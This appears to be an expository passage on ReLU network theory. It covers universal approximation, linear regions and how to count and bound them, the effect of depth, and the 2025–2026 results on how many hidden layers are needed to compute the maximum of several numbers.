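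In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (1993), Leshno, Lin and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on every closed, bounded region if and only if its non-linearity is not a polynomial. The result applies to any non-linearity that is piecewise continuous and bounded on bounded intervals.

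Polynomial non-linearities fail because adding units to a layer does not raise the degree of the polynomial it can produce. Suppose every unit squares its weighted sum. A single unit that computes (x₁ − x₂)² gives exclusive-or on all four binary inputs. But with one input, each unit outputs a quadratic such as (2x + 1)², and a sum of quadratics is at most a quadratic, so even a million units can only produce a parabola or a straight line. The best quadratic approximation to |x| between −1 and 1 is x² + 1/8, which is off by 1/8 at several points, and more units cannot reduce that error. Two ReLU units produce |x| exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

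The general theorem also requires biases. Leshno and colleagues give the example of units that compute sin(wx) with no bias. Every sum of such units is antisymmetric, meaning that its value at −x is minus its value at x, so it cannot approximate the cosine, which has equal values at x and −x. Adding a bias of π/2 fixes this, since sin(x + π/2) = cos(x).

### Building a function from hinges

For ReLU and one input, the proof approximates a curve with straight segments. The graph of ReLU(x − c) is flat to the left of c and rises with slope 1 to the right. Adding a multiple of ReLU(x − c) to a function changes its slope to the right of c and leaves the function unchanged to the left.

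Take the square root between 0 and 4. A line from 0 to 1 has slope 1, and a line from the point (1, 1) to the point (4, 2) has slope 1/3. The first hinge starts the slope at 1 and the second lowers it by 2/3:

ReLU(x) − (2/3)·ReLU(x − 1).

This matches the square root at 0, 1 and 4. Its largest error is 0.25, at x = 1/4, where the root is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.25. Adding a hinge at that point gives

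2·ReLU(x) − (4/3)·ReLU(x − 1/4) − (1/3)·ReLU(x − 1),

and the largest error falls to 0.125. We can keep adding hinges in this way. A continuous function on a closed interval varies as little as we like over short enough stretches, so close enough hinges meet any tolerance.

With several inputs, each unit still bends along only one direction, the one given by its incoming weights. The product of two inputs shows why that is enough, since

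x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4.

Each square depends on a single weighted sum, so hinges along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) can approximate the whole expression. More generally, sums of functions that each depend on one weighted sum can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, a fact that Leshno and colleagues use. The affine map sets the directions along which the non-linearity bends the function.

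### What universality leaves open

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks without trainable hidden layers can represent only a narrow class of functions. Hornik and colleagues asked whether the later successes of networks with hidden layers were "merely flukes", and their theorem ruled out one reason to think so. They concluded that any failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. They also said that their results do not show how many hidden units a given accuracy requires.

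That number can vary enormously even for one function. Parity extends exclusive-or to many inputs and equals 1 when an odd number of them are 1. University of Notre Dame's *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), a set of lecture notes, proves that ReLU networks can compute any function of binary inputs by listing the cases in which the answer is 1. Parity with 20 inputs has 524,288 such cases, so a network that gives each case its own unit needs that many units. But parity depends only on how many inputs are 1, so a network with 20 hinges can also compute it exactly, using a zigzag that goes up and down as the count rises from 0 to 20. Both networks have one hidden layer.

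Each unit in the first network detects one input pattern, while those in the second respond to a count. The theorem holds for both networks, so we can't use it to predict which kind of computation a trained network would perform, or whether training would find either solution. Gradient descent sometimes fails even on ordinary exclusive-or. Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* calls the 1989 result "fairly intuitive and not so useful". That is fair if the aim is to design or explain a network, though the theorem did settle the question it was meant to answer.

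### ReLU as a gate

ReLU also has a simple relation to the linear networks above. It either passes a number on unchanged or replaces it with zero, so it works like a gate that is open when the number is positive. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which gates are open. For a known pattern, we can write the gates as a matrix D with ones on its diagonal for open gates, and zeros everywhere else. A network with one hidden layer then computes

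W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂).

Once the pattern is fixed, the layers combine into a single map, just as linear layers do. Each additional hidden layer contributes its own gate matrix as a factor in the product.

At the input (1,1), the sums in the exclusive-or network are 2 and 1, so both gates are open and D changes nothing. The output weights are (1, −2) and both rows of W₁ are (1, 1), so the combined matrix is

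1·(1, 1) − 2·(1, 1) = (−1, −1).

The biases are 0 and −1, so the constant is 1·0 − 2·(−1) = 2. The network therefore computes 2 − x₁ − x₂ here, the same formula we got by removing the ReLUs. At (0.3, 0.4) the sums are 0.7 and −0.3, so the second gate is closed. The combined matrix becomes (1, 1), the constant becomes 0, and the network computes x₁ + x₂. As *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) explains, the network applies the same affine function to all inputs that share a pattern. Theorists use these sets of inputs to define linear regions.

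The gates also prevent a single set of modes from describing the whole of training, as it does in the exact theory of linear learning, because different training examples can have different gate patterns and the patterns can change as the weights change. For a fixed pattern, *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that each output is a polynomial in the weights and biases, whose degree equals the number of layers, counting the output layer. In the exclusive-or network, for example, each output weight multiplies the weights and bias of a hidden unit. The same kind of product gave the deep linear network its S-shaped curve.

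Once a network's weights are fixed, the combined matrix gives the exact effect of a small change to an input, if no gate switches. Raising x₁ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1 at (1,1) and raises it by 0.1 at (0.3, 0.4). An engineer can compute this matrix for any photograph and read off the effect of changing each pixel slightly, but a slightly different photograph may open other gates and have a different matrix.

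## How a ReLU network cuts its input space into linear regions

A ReLU network has one combined matrix for each activation pattern, so its input space divides into pieces, and the network is an affine map on each piece. In the exclusive-or network, the gates switch along the parallel lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, which cut the plane into three pieces.

| Strip | Open gates | Output |
|---|---|---|
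| x₁ + x₂ below 0 | neither | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ between 0 and 1 | first | x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ above 1 | both | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

Theorists began counting these linear pieces in about 2013. A function with more pieces can follow a more complicated shape. The maximum number of pieces depends only on the architecture, so theorists can compare deep and shallow networks without choosing weights. These counts gave an early argument for depth, because several narrow layers can produce far more pieces than one wide layer with the same number of units. Later work found that random and trained networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum.

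### What counts as a region

With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line. With more inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane, the flat set of points where a weighted sum of the inputs has a fixed value. The hyperplanes of all the units in a layer are together called a hyperplane arrangement.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a maximal connected part of the input space on which the network is a single affine map. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) instead defines it as the set of all inputs that share an activation pattern, meaning that they activate the same ReLUs.

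These definitions can give different counts for the same network. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so it has one affine piece. But it has one activation pattern for positive x, another for negative x, and a third at x = 0, where both gates are closed. The network has one region if we count affine pieces, two if we count only the patterns that hold at more than a single point, and three if we count all patterns.

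Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identified six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. Some require a region to be convex, and one doesn't even require it to be connected. Consider the bump

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. It has four connected pieces but only three different affine functions, because it is zero at both ends. Stargalla and colleagues traced several small errors in earlier papers to such differences. One published algorithm, for instance, counts a different kind of region from the kind its author described.

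The differences matter less for typical weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that for almost all weights, most activation patterns belong to different linear regions. An exception is when every gate in a layer is closed, because the output is then constant regardless of the other gates. The bounds below hold for both linear regions and activation patterns if we ignore patterns that occur only on a boundary.

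### How many regions one layer can make

Start with an empty plane, which is one region, and add lines one at a time so that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. The m-th line crosses each of the m − 1 earlier lines, and the crossings divide it into m stretches. Each stretch cuts an existing region in two, so the m-th line adds m regions. After m lines, the number of regions is

1 + (1 + 2 + … + m) = 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2.

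A layer of 8 units with two inputs can therefore make 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 regions, and a layer of 32 units can make 1 + 32 + 496 = 529. Parallel lines make fewer regions. The two lines in the exclusive-or network are parallel, so they make three regions instead of four.

The argument extends to d inputs. Write R(m, d) for the largest number of regions that m hyperplanes can make. The earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into at most R(m − 1, d − 1) parts, and each part splits one region, so

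R(m, d) = R(m − 1, d) + R(m − 1, d − 1).

The solution is a sum of binomial coefficients,

R(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m hyperplanes. Thomas Zaslavsky published this result in 1975. Random hyperplanes almost always reach the maximum, because they are almost never parallel and almost never meet in a special way.

With one input, the formula gives m + 1, the number of straight pieces that m breakpoints can produce. When a layer has many more units than inputs, the formula grows roughly as mᵈ/d!. When it has no more units than inputs, the formula gives 2ᵐ, so every combination of active and inactive units can occur.

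### Why later boundaries bend

A unit in the second hidden layer takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and a unit in the second layer computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). Its gate switches where h₁ + h₂ = 1.

If both inputs are positive, the boundary is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1. If x₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and the boundary is x₁ = 1. If x₁ is negative, the boundary is x₂ = 1. So the boundary runs vertically up to (1, 0), diagonally to (0, 1), and then horizontally to the left, bending at the two points where it meets the first layer's boundaries.

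The same thing happens in any ReLU network. Within one region of the earlier layers, the input to a later unit is an affine function of x, so the unit's boundary is straight there. The affine function changes at the edge of the region, so the boundary can bend there. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a network that has two inputs and three hidden layers of four units. The third layer's boundaries bend where they meet the boundaries of the first two layers.

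A later boundary can also consist of separate parts. In an example from Serra and colleagues, the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(1 − x) from a single input, and the second layer contains the unit

ReLU(4·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(1 − x) − 3).

The sum inside the outer ReLU is −2x − 1 for negative x and 2x − 1 for x between 0 and 1. It is zero at −1/2 and 1/2, so this unit switches twice, while a unit in the first layer could switch only once.

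### How folding multiplies regions

The unit in this example switches twice because the first layer folds the line. The points −1/2 and 1/2 give the unit the same weighted sum, so it responds to both the same way. The exclusive-or network also folds its input space, giving (0,0) and (1,1) the same value.

Montúfar and colleagues build deep networks with very many linear regions by folding the input space. With two inputs, a layer of four units can compute ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The next layer can add these in pairs to obtain |x₁| and |x₂|, which folds the four quadrants of the plane onto one. Any boundary the next layer creates in that quadrant appears in all four. For example, the single boundary |x₁| + |x₂| = 1 is a diamond in the original plane.

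If the second layer also has four units, their four lines can cut the quadrant into 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions. The fold repeats these regions in each quadrant, so the network has 4 × 11 = 44. A single layer with the same eight units has at most 37. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio had already given the figure of 44 in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), one of the first papers to compare deep and shallow networks this way.

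Wider layers can make more folds. Four units that share one input x can compute the zigzag

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) − 2·ReLU(x − 3),

which goes from 0 to 1 and back twice as x goes from 0 to 4. A layer of eight units can do this for both inputs, which folds a grid of 4 × 4 = 16 squares onto one square. Three such layers fold 16³ = 4,096 small squares onto one. A fourth layer of eight units can cut that square into 37 regions, so the whole network has 4,096 × 37 = 151,552. A single layer of 32 units has at most 529.

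#### Bounds from above

The number of regions also has an upper bound. Within each region formed by the earlier layers, the next layer's boundaries are straight, so eight units can divide it into at most 37 parts. Four layers of eight therefore make at most 37⁴ = 1,874,161 regions, and two layers of four make at most 11² = 121. Serra and colleagues attribute the general form of this bound to a 2017 note by Montúfar. They derive a tighter bound, but it gives the same numbers for two inputs and these widths. They also found a better construction, in which four units divide a line into five useful pieces rather than four. It requires at least three units per input in each layer, so it applies to the layers of eight but not to the layers of four.

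| Architecture, with two inputs | Regions that some weights achieve | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 8 | 37 | 37 |
| Two layers of 4 | 44 | 121 |
| One layer of 32 | 529 | 529 |
| Four layers of 8 | 578,125 | 1,874,161 |

With one output, the 32-unit network with four layers of eight has 249 parameters, and the one with a single layer of 32 has 129. A single-layer network with 249 parameters would have 62 units and at most 1,954 regions, so the deep network still has a very large advantage.

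But the affine maps of the deep network's regions cannot vary independently, because only 249 parameters determine all 578,125 of them. Listing that many affine maps of two inputs takes more than 1.7 million numbers. Montúfar and colleagues suggest that this rigidity might help deep networks generalise. It would help if the target function repeats itself the way the folds do, but the number of regions doesn't show whether the target does.

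Other fields have their own descriptions of these functions. In the theory of splines, which are functions made by joining simple pieces, a ReLU network is a linear spline whose joints depend on the weights. Tropical geometry replaces addition with taking the maximum, and multiplication with addition. A maximum of affine functions is then a kind of polynomial. The exclusive-or network equals

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2),

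a difference of two such polynomials, which plays the part of a fraction in this algebra. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2023), in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, credit tropical geometry with sharp bounds for maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums.

### When depth reduces the maximum

The advantage of depth in these examples depends on the networks having few inputs. Serra and colleagues proved that if there are at least as many inputs as hidden units, a single layer can make more regions than the same units divided equally among several layers. With 16 inputs, for example, one layer of 16 units can make 2¹⁶ = 65,536 regions, but by their bound two layers of eight can make at most 39,203.

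This happens because closed gates discard directions. If only one unit of a layer is open in some region, the input to later layers varies along a single direction there, so all their boundaries in that region are parallel. If every unit is closed, the later layers receive a constant and cannot divide the region. In the exclusive-or network, both gates are closed when x₁ + x₂ is negative, so additional layers could not divide that part of the plane.

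A narrow early layer is therefore especially restrictive. Serra and colleagues checked this in small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They divided 22 hidden units between two layers in different ways and counted every region within the range of possible pixel brightnesses. The counts depended on which layer was narrower, much as the bound does. Among networks with at least four units in each layer, they also saw initial signs that accuracy was related to the number of regions. Networks with fewer than four units in a layer could have many regions and still perform badly.

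### Random networks have far fewer regions

The folding construction needs carefully chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to the weights keeps all the regions, because each region has some volume. Random weights therefore have some chance, possibly tiny, of producing an enormous number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a deep network built to compute a sawtooth with very many teeth, and most of the linear pieces disappeared.

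They also calculated the average number of regions in random networks. In a network with one input, the average number of regions within an interval is roughly proportional to the number of units times the length of the interval. Depth affects this average only through the number of units.

A unit's gate switches wherever its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which varies with x, crosses a level set by the unit's bias. Suppose this level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the sum climbs steadily from 0 to 1, it crosses the level once. If it instead goes up and down five times between 0 and 0.1, it crosses ten times when the level is below 0.1 and never otherwise. The level has a one in ten chance of being that low, so the average is again one crossing.

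The total distance the sum travels up and down determines the average. This distance is the sum's typical slope times the length of the interval. The usual random starting weights have variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. The factor 2 makes up for the half of the signal that ReLU removes on average, so the slope stays about the same from layer to layer, and each unit adds about the same number of regions whichever layer it is in. A zigzag network gets its exponential number of regions from steep sums that cross their levels many times, or from biases that lie exactly where small oscillations occur. Random weights seldom produce either.

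For networks with d inputs and N hidden units, where N is at least d, Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)ᵈ/d!. The constant T depends on the typical slopes and the spread of the biases, and it stays moderate if the network is wide compared with its depth. They also argued informally that the total over the whole space should be about Nᵈ/d!, the same as for a single layer. With two inputs and 32 units, this estimate is 512 regions whether the units form one layer or four, although suitable weights would give the four-layer network more than a thousand times as many.

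When a network has more inputs than units, this bound becomes 2ᴺ, the number of possible activation patterns, so it does not restrict the total number of regions. A small network for 784-pixel images falls into this case, so the more informative results for it concern regions along a line or on a flat slice through the input space.

Goujon and colleagues extended the analysis to other piecewise linear activation functions. Under their assumptions, the average density of regions along a path is at most proportional to the product of depth, width and the number of pieces in the activation function. Adding a layer then has much the same effect as adding its units to existing layers.

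### Training changes the count only modestly

Training starts from a random network and could in principle arrange its weights into folds. Hanin and Rolnick tested this with fully connected networks that learned to classify MNIST digits with 95–98% accuracy. They counted the regions along lines that each passed through the origin and one training image. Before training, the average number of regions on a line was very close to the number of hidden units. It dropped slightly early in training and then rose, but stayed within a small factor of its starting value through 20 passes over the data.

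To test whether the digits were too easy to require many regions, Hanin and Rolnick replaced some of the labels with random ones, which the network had to memorise. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units, 96 in all. The number of regions along lines rose only slightly as the share of random labels increased.

They then trained networks of the same widths to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. With two inputs, the rule of thumb gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions at the start, and the networks began near that number. The count rose during training, and rose more when there was more to memorise, but only by a small factor. The networks failed to learn the hardest tasks. Serra and colleagues' construction shows that some weights for this architecture give at least 44,182,609 regions. Changing the step size or the scale of the starting weights did not bring the count close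 to that.

These experiments undermine the idea that deep networks succeed because they have exponentially many regions. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help more by making training easier than by enlarging the set of functions a network can represent. However, their evidence concerns small, fully connected networks, and two functions with the same number of regions can differ in usefulness. In an example from Montúfar and colleagues, a trained network with two layers of ten units separated two classes more accurately than one with a single layer of 20, and its boundary between the classes had more straight pieces. Depth can evidently help place the pieces well even when a network has far fewer than the maximum number.

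### The length of a curve through the network

Raghu and colleagues proposed another measure of complexity. They move an input along a curve and compare the length of the resulting output curve with that of the original. They reported that for random networks the average length of the output curve grows exponentially with depth, and many people took this as an explanation for the power of deep networks.

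Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found that this is false for ReLU networks with the usual starting weights. The earlier theorem gave a lower bound on the average length, but its denominator was missing a factor of 2. As printed, the bound for a wide network with weights of variance 2/n grows by a factor of about √2 per layer, or 32 over ten layers. With the missing factor restored, the bound shrinks by a factor of about √2 per layer, to 1/32 of the original length after ten layers, so it provides no evidence of growth. Raghu and colleagues confirmed the error.

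Hanin and colleagues also calculated the average itself. If a network has n₀ inputs, n_L outputs and hidden layers of widths n₁, n₂ and so on, the average ratio of output length to input length is approximately

C · √(n_L/n₀) · exp(−(5/8)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)),

where C is a constant slightly below 1 that depends on the number of outputs. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, ten hidden layers of width 100 multiply the length by about 0.94, apart from C. Ten layers of width 10 multiply it by about 0.54. In the researchers' simulations, the average followed this formula closely and fell as depth increased.

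A random layer stretches some directions and shrinks others. When layers are random and independent, the directions that one layer stretches most don't line up with those that the next stretches most, so most of the stretching and shrinking cancels out. If they did line up, the length would grow exponentially.

The output curve's length does grow exponentially when the weights are larger. In a network without biases, doubling every weight in ten successive layers makes the curve 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as long. But doubling doesn't change the sign of any weighted sum, so the gates and the number of regions stay the same. Length therefore depends on the slopes of the pieces as well as their arrangement, and it can't substitute for a region count in ReLU networks. Raghu and colleagues proved a link between length and region count for hard tanh, a non-linearity that is linear in the middle and constant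 at both ends. Their proof assumes that nearly all units are on the constant parts, as happens with large weights.

### Regions near the data

A count of linear regions over the whole input space includes regions that no realistic input reaches. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, instead measure how densely the boundaries between regions lie around the data. They shift the boundaries by adding a little random noise to the biases, then average the density over these shifts and over the inputs, so the measure doesn't depend on whether a boundary falls just to one side of a data point.

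Write zᵢ(x) for the weighted sum in unit i before its bias. The local complexity is then approximately the sum over all units of the average of

(slope of zᵢ at x) × (probability density of the unit's switching level at zᵢ(x)),

where a unit counts only if a path of open gates connects it to the output. A unit contributes most when its sum changes quickly near the data and is close to the level where its gate switches. This is the same calculation that gave one crossing per unit on average in a random network, but Patel and Montúfar apply it to a particular set of weights and a particular collection of data.

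They prove that networks tend to have lower local complexity if their hidden layers vary along only a few directions near the data. They also relate low local complexity to a limit on how much the output varies over the data. This connects local complexity to adversarial robustness, a network's ability to give the same answer when someone slightly alters an input to cause an error.

Humayun and colleagues found in 2024 that the number of regions near the training data drops sharply in the last phase of long training runs, at the same time as the networks become more robust. Patel and Montúfar wanted to explain this result, and saw similar behaviour in their own experiments. Hanin and Rolnick had found nearly constant counts, but they trained for less time and counted regions across whole lines and planes rather than near the data, so the findings don't conflict. In lazy training, where the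 network stays close to its starting weights, the regions hardly change.

### Why nobody can count the regions of a large network

The weights determine every region, but counting the regions takes an impractical amount of time in the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. A fast method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, would therefore also solve a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

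Deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is already hard with two hidden layers. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose inputs stand for the formula's variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Units in the first layer produce a penalty for each condition that the input violates and for values other than 0 and 1. The single unit in the second layer outputs a positive number only if the total penalty is small. The output is therefore zero everywhere unless some assignment makes the formula true, in which case it is positive near that assignment. Deciding whether the network has a second region thus means deciding whether the formula can be true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

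Approximating the number of regions is also hard. For networks with n inputs and at least three hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues use a logical formula to build a network that has one region if the formula cannot be true and at least 2ⁿ + 1 if it can. Any fast method that could tell these counts apart could therefore quickly determine whether the formula can be true. This result and those for two layers apply to the four definitions of a region that depend on the function the network computes rather than on its gates.

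One of their results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. They showed that, if the hypothesis is true, counting regions in networks with at least two hidden layers takes time exponential in the number of inputs. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof that the proof checker Lean verified, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation removes the support for this result, but it doesn't by itself provide a fast way to count regions. The other hardness results rest on weaker assumptions, such as that P differs from NP, which is still an open question.

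The same construction bears on what people can learn from published weights. Stargalla and colleagues show that a fast method can decide whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. With two or more hidden layers, deciding this is as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. These results describe worst cases, and trained networks may be easier to analyze, partly because they seem to have fewer regions. Serra and colleagues counted the regions of their 22-unit networks exactly. Still, full access to the weights doesn't guarantee a practical way to answer even a yes-or-no question about the whole function.

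### What the number of regions leaves out

Even an exact count of the regions would reveal little about what a network does. Changing the output weight −2 in the exclusive-or network to −1 makes it compute "or" instead. Both networks have the same three regions and differ only in the affine map on the last strip.

Conversely, networks that solve the same task can have different numbers of linear regions. The other exclusive-or solution, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), has only two, because both of its units switch between inactive and active along the same line, x₁ + x₂ = 1. The extra region of the three-region network lies where x₁ + x₂ is negative and contains no training examples.

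Counting regions also gives them all equal weight, even though one may contain thousands of photographs and another none. Crossing a boundary may reverse the network's answer or only change its slope by a millionth. Serra and colleagues warn that a network with a separate region for each training example might generalise badly, so more regions are not always better.

Asking which regions a network treats alike can be more informative. Montúfar and colleagues describe a way to do this for a hidden unit in a trained network. They choose two examples that produce similar outputs from the unit, then use the unit's affine map around one example to adjust it until the outputs match exactly. Comparing the two inputs shows what kinds of difference don't affect the unit's output, which is evidence about the folds that training produced.

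The affine map for a single input is exact only up to the nearest boundary. In Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST experiments, the average distance from a random input to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of hidden units. For 100 units, that is between about 0.004 and 0.015. To explain how the network classifies digits in general, a person would therefore need to know how the maps in many regions are related.

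## Whether more layers let a network represent more functions

A deep network can have far more linear regions than a shallow one with the same number of units, but extra width can make up the difference. Counting regions therefore doesn't settle whether depth ever adds new functions. It does if some deep ReLU network computes a function that no shallower network, however wide, can match exactly at every input. The match has to be exact because one wide enough hidden layer can already approximate any such function on a bounded region.

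ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions, which have no jumps and are affine on each of finitely many pieces. A network without hidden layers can represent only affine functions. One hidden layer adds functions such as |x|, and a second adds more. In October 2026, Brunck and colleagues proved that networks with two hidden layers can exactly represent any function that a deeper ReLU network computes.

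### Why the maximum of n numbers decides the question

Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved in 2005 that any continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs is a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of d + 1 affine functions. With one input, each term is the maximum of two affine functions. For example, the bump ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) equals

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 2) + max(0, x − 2).

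So if k hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of d + 1 numbers, they are enough for every continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs. The network runs one copy of the maximum network for each term, side by side, and the output layer adds or subtracts their results. The affine functions inside the terms become part of the first layer's weights. Conversely, the maximum is itself one of these functions, so if it needs more than k hidden layers, k layers are not enough for all of them.

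One hidden layer can compute the maximum of two numbers, since

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

The layer also has to carry the value of a forward, which takes two more units because a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). To find the largest of more than two numbers, the network can compare them in pairs. The first hidden layer finds the larger number in each pair, the second compares those results in pairs, and so on. Four numbers take two hidden layers, eight take three, and n take log₂ n, rounded up. Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee (2018) combined this method with Wang and Sun's theorem and concluded that log₂(d + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, are enough for any function of d inputs.

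For two or three inputs, this number is two. The deep networks that divide the plane into hundreds of thousands of regions therefore all have exact equivalents with two hidden layers, though those layers may have to be very wide. The first undecided case was four inputs, where the answer depends on how many hidden layers are needed to compute the maximum of five numbers.

### Why one hidden layer is not enough

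Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu proved in 2017 that a network with one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers, even when one of them is fixed at zero, as in max(0, x₁, x₂).

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit bends the output along an entire straight line, changing the slope by the same amount everywhere on it. If several units share a line, their combined change in slope is also constant along it. Any other unit's line crosses it at no more than one point, so those units can't cancel the bend on part of it. The network therefore bends along all of the line x₁ = 0 or none of it.

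The function max(0, x₁, x₂) bends along only half of the line x₁ = 0. Where x₂ is negative, the function bends because the largest value switches from 0 to x₁ as x₁ becomes positive. It doesn't bend where x₂ is positive, because x₂ is the largest value just to either side of the line. A second hidden layer can produce a bend that stops partway because its boundaries can turn.

### The conjecture that depth must grow

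In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no ReLU network can compute the maximum of a list of numbers with fewer hidden layers than the tree of pairwise maxima. If so, the maximum of five numbers would need three hidden layers, the maximum of nine would need four, and the required depth would grow without limit as the list got longer.

Several groups proved lower bounds for restricted kinds of network. Haase, Hertrich and Loho (2023) proved the conjecture for networks with integer weights. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert (2025) showed that if the weights are fractions whose denominators are not divisible by a prime p, computing the maximum of n numbers takes at least log_p n hidden layers, rounded up. Valerdi proved the conjecture for input-convex networks, which restrict the signs of their weights so that the output is always convex. Grillo, Hertrich and Loho (2025) proved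 a weaker bound, of order log log n, for networks that bend only where two inputs are equal.

But nobody had found a function that needed more than two hidden layers when the weights were unrestricted. The special cases were evidence for the conjecture only if the restrictions were unimportant.

### A formula for five numbers

Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, refuted the conjecture with an explicit formula:

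max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

The table defines the nine terms and gives their values when the inputs are 5, 1, 4, 3 and 2.

| Term | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | max(max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄)) | 10 |
| P₂ | max(max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₂, x₃) + max(x₂, x₄)) | 7 |
| P₃ | max(max(2x₅, x₃ + x₄), max(x₃, x₁) + max(x₃, x₂)) | 9 |
| P₄ | max(max(2x₅, x₃ + x₄), max(x₄, x₁) + max(x₄, x₂)) | 8 |
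| Q | max(2x₅, max(x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄)) | 7 |
| R₁₃ | max(max(2x₅, x₁ + x₃), max(x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄)) | 9 |
| R₁₄ | max(max(2x₅, x₁ + x₄), max(x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄)) | 8 |
| R₂₃ | max(max(2x₅, x₂ + x₃), max(x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄)) | 7 |
| R₂₄ | max(max(2x₅, x₂ + x₄), max(x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄)) | 7 |

The first five values add up to 41 and the last four to 31. Half the difference is 5, which is the largest input. The first hidden layer computes the inner maxima, the second computes the outer ones, and the output layer combines the nine terms.

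The same cancellation happens whenever x₁ is the largest input. Multiplying out the sums inside P₂ shows that P₂ is the largest of 2x₅, x₁ + x₂, 2x₂, x₂ + x₃, x₂ + x₄ and x₃ + x₄. Since x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and x₄, neither 2x₂ nor x₂ + x₄ exceeds x₁ + x₂, so we drop both. The four remaining sums are the ones in R₂₃, so P₂ and R₂₃ cancel. In the same way, P₃ cancels R₁₃, P₄ cancels R₁₄, and Q cancels R₂₄. This leaves P₁, which equals 2x₁ because no two inputs add up to more than that.

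Swapping x₁ with x₂, x₃ with x₄, or the first pair with the second only rearranges the terms, so the argument also covers the cases where x₂, x₃ or x₄ is largest. If x₅ is largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅, and the formula gives ½(5 − 4)·2x₅ = x₅.

Bakaev and colleagues then used the formula repeatedly to build deeper networks, in which each additional layer roughly triples how many numbers the network can handle. They compare this to Volker Strassen's 1969 discovery that two-by-two matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying that saving repeatedly gave a faster way to multiply large matrices. The required depth still grows with the logarithm of n, however, and Bakaev and colleagues could not determine whether two layers were enough for six numbers.

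### A computer search reaches twelve

In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* gave formulas with two hidden layers for up to twelve numbers. The researchers looked for a weighted sum of terms that each take the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima, such as

max(max(x₁, x₂) + max(x₃, x₄), max(x₁, x₅) + max(x₂, x₃)).

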